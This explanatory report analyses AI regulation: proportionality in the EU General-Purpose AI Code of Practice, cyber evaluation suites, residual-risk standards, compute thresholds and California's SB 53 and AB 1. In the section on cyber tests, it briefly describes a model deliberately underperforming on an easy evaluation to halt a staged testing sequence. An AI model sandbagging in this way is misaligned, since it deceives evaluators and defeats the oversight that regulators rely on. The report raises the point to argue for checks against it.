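### What a provider gains by following the Code

The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code. It promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance would bring. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

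The certainty has limits. Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that adherence also does not create a legal presumption of conformity, which would require an authority to show that the company had fallen short. The Commission could therefore accept that a provider followed every measure and still find a breach of Article 55.

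That case would be awkward to bring because the Commission itself has endorsed the Code as adequate. The Act also tells the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when setting a fine. The main practical benefit is probably that the provider and the AI Office start from the same list of measures and argue only about whether each is good enough.

### How much testing is proportionate

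Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, but an evaluation can be an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or months of simulated attacks. After the AI Office convened a series of workshops, Mougan and colleagues used the three parts of the EU test to compare such evaluations. Several of them work at the office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

A suitable evaluation has to provide enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

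- It is realistic, so it reflects real conditions such as noisy inputs, incomplete information and human behaviour.
- It is sensitive, so it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, reveals little.
- It is specific, so it measures abilities that matter for the risk in question, such as a step in a cyberattack.
- It is rigorous, so its results are valid and reliable.

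A test can meet each criterion to varying degrees. Under the proposal, regulators would decide case by case how much is enough, with advice from scientists.

They consider an evaluation necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the evaluation. It also includes intrusion, such as giving testers access to sensitive parts of a model or interrupting its service.

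They picture this as a graph with burden on one axis and information on the other. Each testing method is a curve, because testers can add tasks or give the model better tools, which makes the method more informative but also more burdensome. Some points are wasteful because another test gives the same information with less burden. The remaining points form a frontier, along which more information always means more burden.

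Balancing means choosing a point on that frontier. The right point depends on the latest estimate of the model's risk and the evaluators' confidence in it. It also depends on the provider's size and capacity, how it releases the model, and whether its difficulties are "self-inflicted". For example, a company that has promised customers an early launch would have a weak case for objecting that a test takes too long.

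Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that take little effort and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Because EU law also includes a precautionary principle, they give considerable weight to testing until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate, so their approach somewhat favours safety.

### Three cyber tests, from cheap to demanding

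The paper uses the example of a malicious user who wants an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing test suites. In all three, a model works through tasks step by step in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval takes the least effort to set up and run. It points the model to the code where its designers planted flaws. Real attackers get no such help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown the code containing it is unlikely to find one unaided.

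BountyBench more closely matches the conditions in which security experts work. Its tasks cover more stages of an attack, so evaluators can see where a model gets stuck. But they also have to set up and coordinate several systems, and each run costs more.

CyberGym tests a larger and more varied set of flaws, and the model has to both find and exploit them. The larger number of tasks makes the results more statistically reliable. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive of the three.

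Mougan and colleagues concluded that none of the three suites makes another unnecessary, because each can provide some level of information that the other two cannot match at a lower burden. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval by default, and BountyBench or even CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

This sequence depends on the model performing as well as it can on the easy test. A model that deliberately underperforms would stop the process at the stage that requires the least effort, so evaluators need some check for sandbagging before they treat a failure as reassuring.

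The method leaves the hardest decisions to judgement. Mougan and colleagues give no minimum amount of information for a suitable test. They acknowledge that information has several dimensions, so one test may be more realistic and another more rigorous. Someone then has to decide whether the difference matters. They did not choose a point on the frontier even for their own example, because that would require all the evidence about a particular model. They say the final choice requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

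They also asked researchers who build tests to publish how much information each test provides and what it costs, compared with the alternatives. This would help a regulator rule out wasteful tests, but it would help much less with choosing between a good test and a better, more expensive one.

### An invented example with three tests

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of possessing a dangerous ability, and that a regulator can require one of three tests. The longer tests give the model more tasks and more time, so they miss fewer dangerous models. If a test detects the ability, the provider adds safeguards that prevent the harm. If it misses, the expected cost includes the harm as well as the test:

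$$\text{Expected cost} = c + p \times m \times H$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the test, $p$ the chance that the model is dangerous, $m$ the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and $H$ the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The example leaves out false alarms.

| Test | Cost | Share missed | Expected cost if harm is €100 million | Expected cost if harm is €1 billion |
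|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | €50,000 | 40% | €2.05 million | €20.05 million |
| Medium | €400,000 | 20% | €1.4 million | €10.4 million |
| Long | €3 million | 10% | €3.5 million | €8 million |

If the regulator requires a suitable test to detect at least half of dangerous models, all three tests are suitable. All three are also necessary in the EU sense, because each detects more dangerous models than any cheaper test. A fourth test that cost €500,000 and missed 20% of dangerous models would not be necessary, because the medium test detects as many for less money.

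Which test is best depends on the size of the harm. The medium test is best at €100 million and the long test at €1 billion, with the switch at €520 million. No one can estimate the harm from a large cyberattack that precisely. The 5% figure is just as uncertain, and doubling it to 10% would halve the switching point to €260 million.

The short test takes little effort, but it would also be a poor first test in a sequence because a model that shows no dangerous ability on it still has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. HonestCyberEval is better suited to screening because its designers made the task easier than the real one, so a capable model should rarely fail it.

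The formula treats €1 of testing and €1 of harm as equal, but the provider pays for the test and other people may suffer the harm. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the two amounts should count equally.

### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Testing and safeguards never remove every risk, so Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The wording does not specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later.

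Fraser and Bello y Villarino examined earlier drafts of this article in 2023, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". It took the phrase from the EU's rules on medical devices but left out their definition, under which a maker need not reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance between benefit and risk. Without that limit, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued, a provider could always add one more precaution. They compared this to a speed limit of 5 km per hour, which would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless.

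They preferred the Parliament's version, in which risks had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". Courts already decide what is reasonable in negligence cases by considering how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution reduces the usefulness of the activity. ISO's guidance on medical devices gives an example of the last factor. A manufacturer could make an electrosurgical unit safer by reducing its power until it no longer worked, but the guidance does not require this.

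The CV ranking tool described earlier wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. If a human reviewer rechecked all 5,000 applicants at €10 each, the review would cost €50,000 and might correct five errors, or €10,000 per error. The phrase "as far as possible" would seem to require the review. Under a test of reasonableness, the answer would depend on whether saving a qualified nurse from an unfair rejection is worth €10,000, and whether a cheaper measure, such as retraining the tool, would correct most of the errors.

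Fraser and Bello y Villarino did not want costs and risks to count equally, so they suggested the British standard of reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this standard, a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and some regulators allow a larger disproportion when the risk is greater. In the invented example, if the harm is €100 million, moving from the medium to the long test costs an extra €2.6 million and prevents €0.5 million of expected harm, so the extra cost is 5.2 times the benefit. The long test would fail a simple comparison of cost and benefit, but a regulator applying the British standard could argue that this is not grossly disproportionate. The article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also links acceptable remaining risk to this standard.

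The final Article 9 combines the drafts. It covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or through technical information, as the Council of the EU had proposed. It replaces "as far as possible" with the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible", but drops "reasonably" before "judged". Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" works only alongside other requirements of reasonableness. Read alone, the phrase would require the provider of the ranking tool to stop ranking people, because stopping is feasible and would eliminate the errors. The phrase "appropriate balance" elsewhere in the article gives providers some basis for a milder reading.

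Fraser and Bello y Villarino also worried about who makes these judgements. Engineers and standards bodies have little experience of weighing fundamental rights, and providers have a commercial interest in low standards. They wanted a regulator with political legitimacy to give guidance, and the people affected by a system to have a say. Recital 65 in the Act's preamble goes a small way towards this. It asks providers to document and explain their choices and to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant", but lets the provider decide when their involvement is relevant.

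They also worried that the "state of the art" might come to mean whatever large technology companies do. In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino attributed to competition with OpenAI. If industry practice sets the legal standard, a decision like Google's can lower the duty for everyone. The Code guards against this by defining best practice as what providers themselves accept, and the state of the art as going beyond it. But proving what lies beyond current practice is harder than observing what companies do.

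### Fines for misjudging what is proportionate

The main objection to proportionality clauses is that a company that risks a fine should be able to know its duties before it acts. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The company can check its revenue and training compute in advance, but it may learn what "proportionate" meant only after an accident, when every precaution it left out will seem justified.

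The objection is weaker at the extremes. A provider that released a powerful model without testing it for cyberattacks could not claim to have been surprised. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that courts rarely calculate reasonableness exactly and mainly try to avoid obvious disproportion in either direction. The uncertainty is greatest for a provider that did a fair amount of testing but could have done more, which probably describes most serious developers.

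Official guidance can narrow that middle ground. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on fitting quality management to the provider's size, and the Commission has planned guidelines on which elements smaller companies may simplify. But such guidance does not bind courts, and authorities in other countries need not follow Spain's.

Codes can go further by giving figures. The Code of Practice says at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. It requires at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes the outside attackers whom providers must guard against as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A security team can plan much more easily around this description than around a requirement for "adequate"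 protection.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. Industry had objected that fixed requirements, such as a set percentage of engineering hours, would lock in current methods when better ones might appear. This is a fair point, but leaving out the indicators gave companies less certainty than they might have had. Much of the final Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods, so a test that satisfied it in 2025 may not satisfy it now.

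Technical standards offer stronger protection for high-risk systems because they can carry a presumption of conformity, which the Code lacks. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the quality management standard will carry this presumption once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. According to the description of the draft, *prEN 18286*, implementation "can take into account the size of the provider" while keeping the required rigour. This nearly repeats Article 17(2), so the standard will give companies little help in interpreting that clause.

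Precedent on these clauses will take years to develop. Courts have decided many negligence cases but none yet on the high-risk duties, because the EU postponed those duties, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Few companies provide models with systemic risk, so disputes about the Code will be rare, and the parties may settle many of these disputes privately.

Companies can also ask the regulator how much effort a clause requires. This works best for a handful of large developers that are in regular contact with the AI Office. An informal answer can settle a question in days, but competitors cannot see it and courts don't have to follow it. Relying on such answers also gives the regulator more discretion. The Code, for example, lets a provider submit its full report on a new model up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith.

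A company that thinks the regulator has asked for too much can challenge the demand under the EU test. But as Mougan and colleagues explain, courts leave regulators some discretion when a decision depends on a complex technical assessment. Most decisions about how to test an AI model depend on one, so this limit on regulators protects companies least where the rules are least clear about what companies must do.

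Vagueness also helps companies that want to do less. They can choose a favourable estimate of the risk, although they cannot escape a proportionality clause by staying just under a number. Suppose a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 300 independent trials. The observed rate is zero, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could be as high as 1%. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a cautious assessor would use the upper limit, while one who wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation could use a lower figure. The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin for such uncertainty, which also leaves room for judgment.

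### How EU banking law defined a small bank

Banking regulators have dealt with the same difficulty for longer. International standard-setters designed the Basel rules on bank capital for large banks that operate across borders, but many governments also applied them to smaller banks, such as village savings banks. BIS's *Proportionality in banking regulation* explains that the rules became more complex after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, which led to a debate about proportionality.

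EU rules on bank governance contain a proportionality clause much like those in the AI Act, which requires banks to take account of their size, their internal organisation and the nature, scale and complexity of their activities. The clause works tolerably well for questions such as how many committees a board needs, but badly for reporting, because banks have to know which forms to file and supervisors need comparable figures from similar banks.

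In 2019 the EU therefore added a definition of a "small and non-complex institution" to its Capital Requirements Regulation. Such a bank may publish less information, less often, and can apply to use a simpler calculation of its long-term funding. To qualify, it must have averaged at most €5 billion in assets over the previous four years. It must also do little trading, hold few derivatives, do more than 75% of its business within the European Economic Area, and not use internal models to calculate its capital requirements. A supervisor can still exclude a bank that meets the numerical tests if its risk profile or its links with other banks make it unsuitable.

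Lawmakers wanted to treat small banks more lightly in general, and ended up writing a long definition, a number and a discretionary exception. The proportionality clause had left open how much was proportionate for a given bank. The definition largely replaced that with the narrower question of whether the bank was small and simple, which was easier to answer because banks already had audited figures for their assets, trading and derivatives.

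The AI Act has begun to change in the same way. Article 17(2) originally referred only to the size of the provider's organisation. The 2026 amendment added that the proportionality rule applies "in particular" to SMEs and small mid-caps, which EU law defines by staff and financial figures. ACT, a trade group that had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, welcomed the extension in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). A company can now check whether it is in one of these groups, but the article still does not specify how much simpler its quality management may be.

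A bank's assets measure how much money is at stake if it fails, but a company's number of employees is a poor measure of how much harm its AI system can do. The Code addresses harm through a separate definition, that of a "similarly safe or safer model". A provider that releases a smaller version of an existing model can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the existing model qualifies as a safe reference, for instance because it has been through the full assessment, and the new model meets three conditions. The new model must raise no materially different scenario for that risk, score no higher on relevant short benchmarks, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk.

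The exemption saves much work on models that add little risk, but its boundaries are much less clear than those of the banking definition. Providers may disregard "minor" increases in capability if the risk does not rise materially, and benchmark scores may differ within a "negligible" margin of error. A provider whose new model scores two points higher than the old one has to persuade the AI Office that the difference is minor, whereas a bank can mostly determine its status by adding up four years of accounts.

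## Who moves the line: updates, designations and rebuttals

President Biden's executive order set the $10^{26}$ threshold in October 2023, and by 2026 Anthropic was releasing some frontier models below it. When a threshold goes out of date, someone has to change the number or designate individual models that fall below it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can do both. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, and a bill introduced in December 2026 would lower it to a tenth of its present level.

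### Notification and rebuttal in the EU

The two weeks that Article 52 of the AI Act gives a provider to notify the Commission begin when its model passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, or when the provider learns that it will. The provider can usually tell from its compute budget. A model with 400 billion active parameters passes the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (4 \times 10^{11})} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}$$

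If the provider plans to train on 15 trillion tokens, it will pass the threshold less than a third of the way through. But it knows the planned size of the run when it reserves the chips, so the two weeks may begin before training does. Recital 112 in the Act's preamble similarly says that providers allocate compute in advance and can therefore tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold.

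The provider may include a rebuttal with its notification. It bears the burden of proving that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

Suppose a company trained a model inefficiently, using $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the model scores far below the best ones on every test. The company has a good argument that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Act defines these by comparison with the most advanced models. But the rebuttal has to be about risk, and a model two years behind the frontier might still help someone write malware, so low scores alone may not be enough.

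In their comments to the California working group, Arnold and Bernardo recommended exemption processes of roughly this kind. A developer could get an exemption if its model had not contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or had fallen out of use. They pointed out that these processes can differ in who decides, how much evidence the developer needs and whether the exemption is permanent. The EU chose a strict version, in which the provider supplies the evidence and the regulator decides. SB 53 has no such process, even for obsolete models.

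### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model that has not passed $10^{25}$ FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the Act's enforcement. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
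- training compute, which the Commission may also estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
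- the number of registered end-users

The only figure in the list is 10,000 business users, and the criteria are not weighted. A provider can therefore tell that its model is a candidate for designation, but not whether the Commission will designate it.

The same vagueness makes the rule harder to avoid. If a developer distils a frontier model into a student trained with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the compute presumption does not apply to the student, but the Commission could still designate it because of its test scores and many business customers. The Commission could also designate a model that a developer holds at $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to keep it out of the systemic-risk class.

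The Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which suggests that the drafters had biology in mind, but a model that can only read and write DNA may not be general enough to designate, even if it is very dangerous.

Under Article 52, the provider of a model that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The article does not expressly give the same right to the provider of a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind newer models.

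### Changing the EU's number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under a power in an existing law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three months. An objection from either one blocks the change. The Commission can use the same procedure to add benchmarks and update the criteria in Annex XIII.

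The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers need less compute for the same ability. More efficient hardware can be a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford $10^{25}$ FLOP and the class comes to include many models that are no longer among the most advanced. Which reason should take priority depends on whether the threshold is meant to identify dangerous models or the most advanced ones. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second reading.

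As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a designation under Article 52 or a delegated act changing the threshold. It has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only since that August. Providers therefore have little precedent for judging how strong a rebuttal must be or how far below $10^{25}$ the Commission might go.

### California's yearly review

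The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have given a similar power to the state's Attorney General, who could have updated the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said this would keep the law "responsive to technological advancements". By September the legislature had replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The committee listed the removal of the power among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

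When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that any framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted this passage in its analysis of SB 53.

The review provision, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.14* (2025), requires the department to recommend whether and how to update three definitions so that each serves a stated aim. "Frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development. "Frontier developer" should apply to developers of frontier models who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced frontier developers.

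In doing so, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The department must also take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. It must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act uses $10^{26}$, so if Congress passed it with that figure, this requirement would be a reason to leave California's threshold unchanged.

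The three practical questions closely follow the considerations in the draft California report: determination time, measurability and external verifiability. Arnold and Bernardo had urged the working group to add others, including how closely a threshold tracks risk and how easily companies can circumvent it, but the statute lists neither. The department can still raise them under its general duty to reflect technological developments, but the listed criteria favour a threshold that people can check over one that measures danger well. They make the department more likely to recommend a different amount of compute than a different kind of test.

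The Department of Technology is also an odd choice of agency. According to the committee's analysis, its existing job is to approve and oversee the state's own information technology projects. Judging which models are at the frontier requires different expertise, and the department will probably depend heavily on outsiders for it.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) gives no end date for the series. The department sends its report to the legislature, which may ignore it and must pass a bill to act on it. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they contain an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. A recommendation made on 1 January 2027 would therefore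 ordinarily change the law on 1 January 2028.

### The November report and AB 1

In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked governments, banks and private companies, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety recommendations with a panel of experts. The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Its recommendations include independent testing and letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

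The Governor of California summarised the report as calling for baseline standards for "all AI companies" and independent oversight of "powerful AI models", without giving a compute figure for either. Taken literally, standards for all AI companies would apply regardless of the $10^{26}$ line. The state would then need to decide what counts as an AI company, including whether the term covers the maker of a spam filter or a bank with a credit scorecard.

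The legislature's first response kept a compute threshold. AB 1, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill of 7 December, lowers the threshold for a frontier model to $10^{25}$ FLOP, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 and SB 27 as implementing the November report and in places going further. Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out the other main changes.

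| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than $10^{26}$ operations | $10^{25}$ FLOP |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Assessing catastrophic risk | Large developers follow and publish their own framework | Developers assess frontier models before internal use and release |
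| Outside oversight | Large developers describe their use of outside evaluators | The state assigns evaluators who work inside large developers |

The change in the entity threshold may matter as much as the lower compute threshold. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year on research and has no revenue is in the lower tier under SB 53 but would be in the upper tier under AB 1. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that the bill would cover more companies and more of the development process.

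A tenfold cut sounds drastic, but much of it only makes up for better algorithms. If AB 1 takes effect in January 2028, 51 months will have passed since Biden's order. On the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer could then match a $10^{26}$ FLOP model from October 2023 with

$$10^{26} \times 2^{-51/8} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

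AB 1's line is about eight times that figure. At the slow end of the range, with a halving every 14 months, the figure is $8 \times 10^{24}$, close to the bill's line. These extrapolations suggest that AB 1 would at most restore the original line, if the line is meant to cover models above a fixed level of ability.

The bill has strong political support. According to Mowshowitz, the Attorney General and the state's Department of Justice are co-sponsors, and the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. Newsom will leave office before the legislature can pass it, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the November recommendations. Passing the bill would not change the thresholds in New York and Illinois, which copied California's $10^{26}$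 into their own statutes. A model at $5 \times 10^{25}$ would then count as a frontier model in California but not in the other two states.

### Would $10^{25}$ burden small firms?

Anthropic has proposed the same figure, $10^{25}$, and would limit the rules to large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that the cutoff would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that well-funded laboratories could absorb more easily.

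Sacks is right that compliance costs are a bigger burden for small companies. A safety programme that costs $2 million a year (an invented figure) would take 5% of a $40 million research budget but 0.02% of a $10 billion one. But this is an argument for exempting small companies, and rules limited to large developers already exempt them. A company with a $40 million budget could train a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP and still have no obligations under Anthropic's proposal, if the law sets the threshold for "large" above the company's size.

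The objection has more force against AB 1, because some of the bill's duties apply to every frontier developer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that a $10^{26}$ FLOP model costs about $100 million to train, which implies roughly $10 million for a $10^{25}$ FLOP model. The company with the $40 million budget could afford that. It has no duties under SB 53, but under AB 1 it would have to report incidents within 24 hours and assess its models for catastrophic risk. The state would not assign it evaluators, because it spends less than $100 million.

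Few independent developers can spend $10 million on one training run, and fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2024. The number of such organisations will grow as computing gets cheaper. A spending test limits this effect, because more efficient chips do not make a company large. The main dispute is over where to set this second threshold. Under AB 1, a company that spends $120 million on frontier research is "large" and would have evaluators in its offices, as would the biggest laboratories, which may spend many times as much. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion would exclude that company.

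Sacks also objected that the rules would extend to much less capable systems. EconoTimes puts the leading models at about $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line of $10^{25}$. This is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than $10^{26}$. If leading models can be trained with that little compute, $10^{25}$ is much closer to the frontier than a hundredfold gap suggests, and a line at $10^{26}$ would not cover some of them.

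### Legislature, agency or formula

AB 1 would change the threshold by statute. The EU lets an agency change it, and a law could also include a formula that adjusts it automatically.

| Method | Speed | Predictability for developers | Risk of overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Usually a year or more | High between changes, but each change can be large | Low, because elected members vote on each change |
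| Agency | Months | Depends on the schedule and the notice it must give | High if the law sets no limits |
| Formula | No delay | High if its inputs are public | High over time, because the number keeps moving after the reason for it has gone |

Updating the threshold late leaves capable models outside the law, but an early change can also be wrong. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. The dilemma is worst for a legislature, because it may not return to the subject for years. An agency that reviews the threshold every year can make a smaller change and correct it at the next review.

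A formula removes both delay and discretion, and legislatures often use one to adjust sums of money for inflation. But algorithmic progress has no official index as inflation does, so the legislature would have to choose a rate, and the plausible rates lead to very different thresholds. A threshold that starts at $10^{26}$ in October 2023 and halves every 14 months reaches $8 \times 10^{24}$ by January 2028. If it halves every five months, it reaches about $8.5 \times 10^{22}$.

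The legislature would also have to decide on a direction. To keep covering the same level of ability, the number should fall. To keep covering only the largest models, it should rise with them. Heim and Koessler put the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, which would take a $10^{26}$ line to

$$10^{26} \times 4^{51/12} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

by January 2028. That is about 30,000 times the threshold that halves every eight months. A falling formula would eventually bring in almost everyone. With an eight-month halving time, it reaches $6.9 \times 10^{22}$ by October 2030, which is below the amount at which the Commission currently treats a model as general-purpose at all.

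No formula can settle whether the threshold is meant to track catastrophic risk or the frontier, and SB 53 does not fully settle it either. Its findings are about catastrophic risk, which is a reason to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but the aims it gives the Department of Technology are about the frontier, which may be a reason to raise it. The department could cite the statute in support of either $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$ operations.

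### Purpose clauses and fixed review dates

Arnold and Bernardo, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, thought updating was perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They saw three obstacles to letting an agency update the rules. Companies may be unable to plan if the rules change without warning. Legislators fear that an agency will stretch the law far beyond its original subject, for instance by using a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. The agency may also lack the necessary knowledge.

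For the first problem, they proposed reviews at fixed intervals, with set procedures, notice and a chance to comment. For the third, they proposed naming a competent agency and giving it enough money, data and expert advice, as well as the capacity to act between reviews when necessary.

Their answer to overreach is a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and limits later changes to that purpose. In one of their examples, an update may extend the law only to the "most advanced models to date" in some field, or to models that add substantially to the risk of a named harm. Because either condition is enough, the agency can lower the threshold for dangerous models even when they are no longer the most advanced, which deals with the conflict over which way to move the threshold. A purpose clause can also tell the agency to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little risk.

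SB 53 contains much of what Arnold and Bernardo recommended: a fixed yearly date for review, stated aims, criteria and a duty to hear from outsiders. But they proposed such safeguards for an agency that could change the definitions itself, whereas the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

A law could let the department change the threshold itself, within tight limits. Suppose the department could change it once a year, by a factor of three at most and with six months' notice. If it acted on 1 January 2027, the threshold could fall from $10^{26}$ to $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ that July and to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in July 2028. AB 1 would be faster if it took effect in January 2028, so tight limits would remove much of an agency's advantage in speed. With a limit of a factor of ten, the threshold could reach $10^{25}$ by July 2027, but developers would have only six months to prepare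 for a much larger change.

SB 27 shows that some Californian legislators are now willing to delegate more. Under the bill, the state's emergency services office would conduct a quarterly review of its limits on using AI to build AI. Those limits determine how strict the rules are for companies the law already covers, so an error would not bring new companies under the law, but it could still be very costly for the companies affected. Quarterly changes would also give them little time to adjust.

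"Most advanced" is as vague in a purpose clause that limits an agency as it is in a definition of "frontier model", but it does less harm there. If a law applied directly to "the most advanced models", every developer would have to interpret the phrase before each release. With a purpose clause, the agency interprets it once a year and publishes a compute threshold, and developers only have to check their compute against it. A company that thinks the agency has gone too far can challenge the threshold in court, and the ruling will apply to everyone.

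## The same five cases under each device, and how laws combine them

Compute thresholds, size tests, capability triggers, lists of uses and proportionality clauses can give different answers about the same model. Five invented cases show how far apart the answers are:

1. The frontier model. A laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train one of the best models on the market. It has never trained a larger one.
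2. The distilled model. A start-up with $5 million in revenue uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to train a coding assistant on the answers of another company's much larger model.
3. The fine-tuned model. A company with $200 million in revenue, which spends $40 million a year on AI, fine-tunes an open model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. It sells the result to employers for ranking job applicants. The original model took $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.
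4. The virus model. A firm of 20 people uses $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model on the genomes of human viruses.
5. The internal model. Another laboratory, also with $10 billion in annual revenue, uses $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train a model that only its own researchers use.

The table shows each device applied alone. The compute thresholds are the EU's $10^{25}$ and the American states' $10^{26}$, and the size test is SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, without its compute test. Existing proportionality clauses apply only to companies that a law already covers, so the last column uses a hypothetical duty of proportionate care on every AI developer.

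| | Compute | Developer's size | Capability trigger | EU list of high-risk uses | Proportionate care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | EU yes, states no | Yes | Yes, if tests show a dangerous ability | Only if the provider fails to exclude listed uses | Yes |
| Distilled model | EU light duties only, states no | No | Only if someone tests it | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuned model | EU depends on what the company knows, states probably no | No | Only if someone tests it | Yes | Yes |
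| Virus model | No | No | Only if someone tests it | No | Yes |
| Internal model | States yes, EU unclear | Yes | Yes, if tests show a dangerous ability | No | Yes |
| When the developer knows | Usually before training | Each January | After testing | When it decides how to sell the product | Often only after a ruling |
| Who decides | The developer, by counting; in the EU the Commission can also designate | The developer, from its accounts | The developer | The provider, then a national authority | The developer, then an authority or court |

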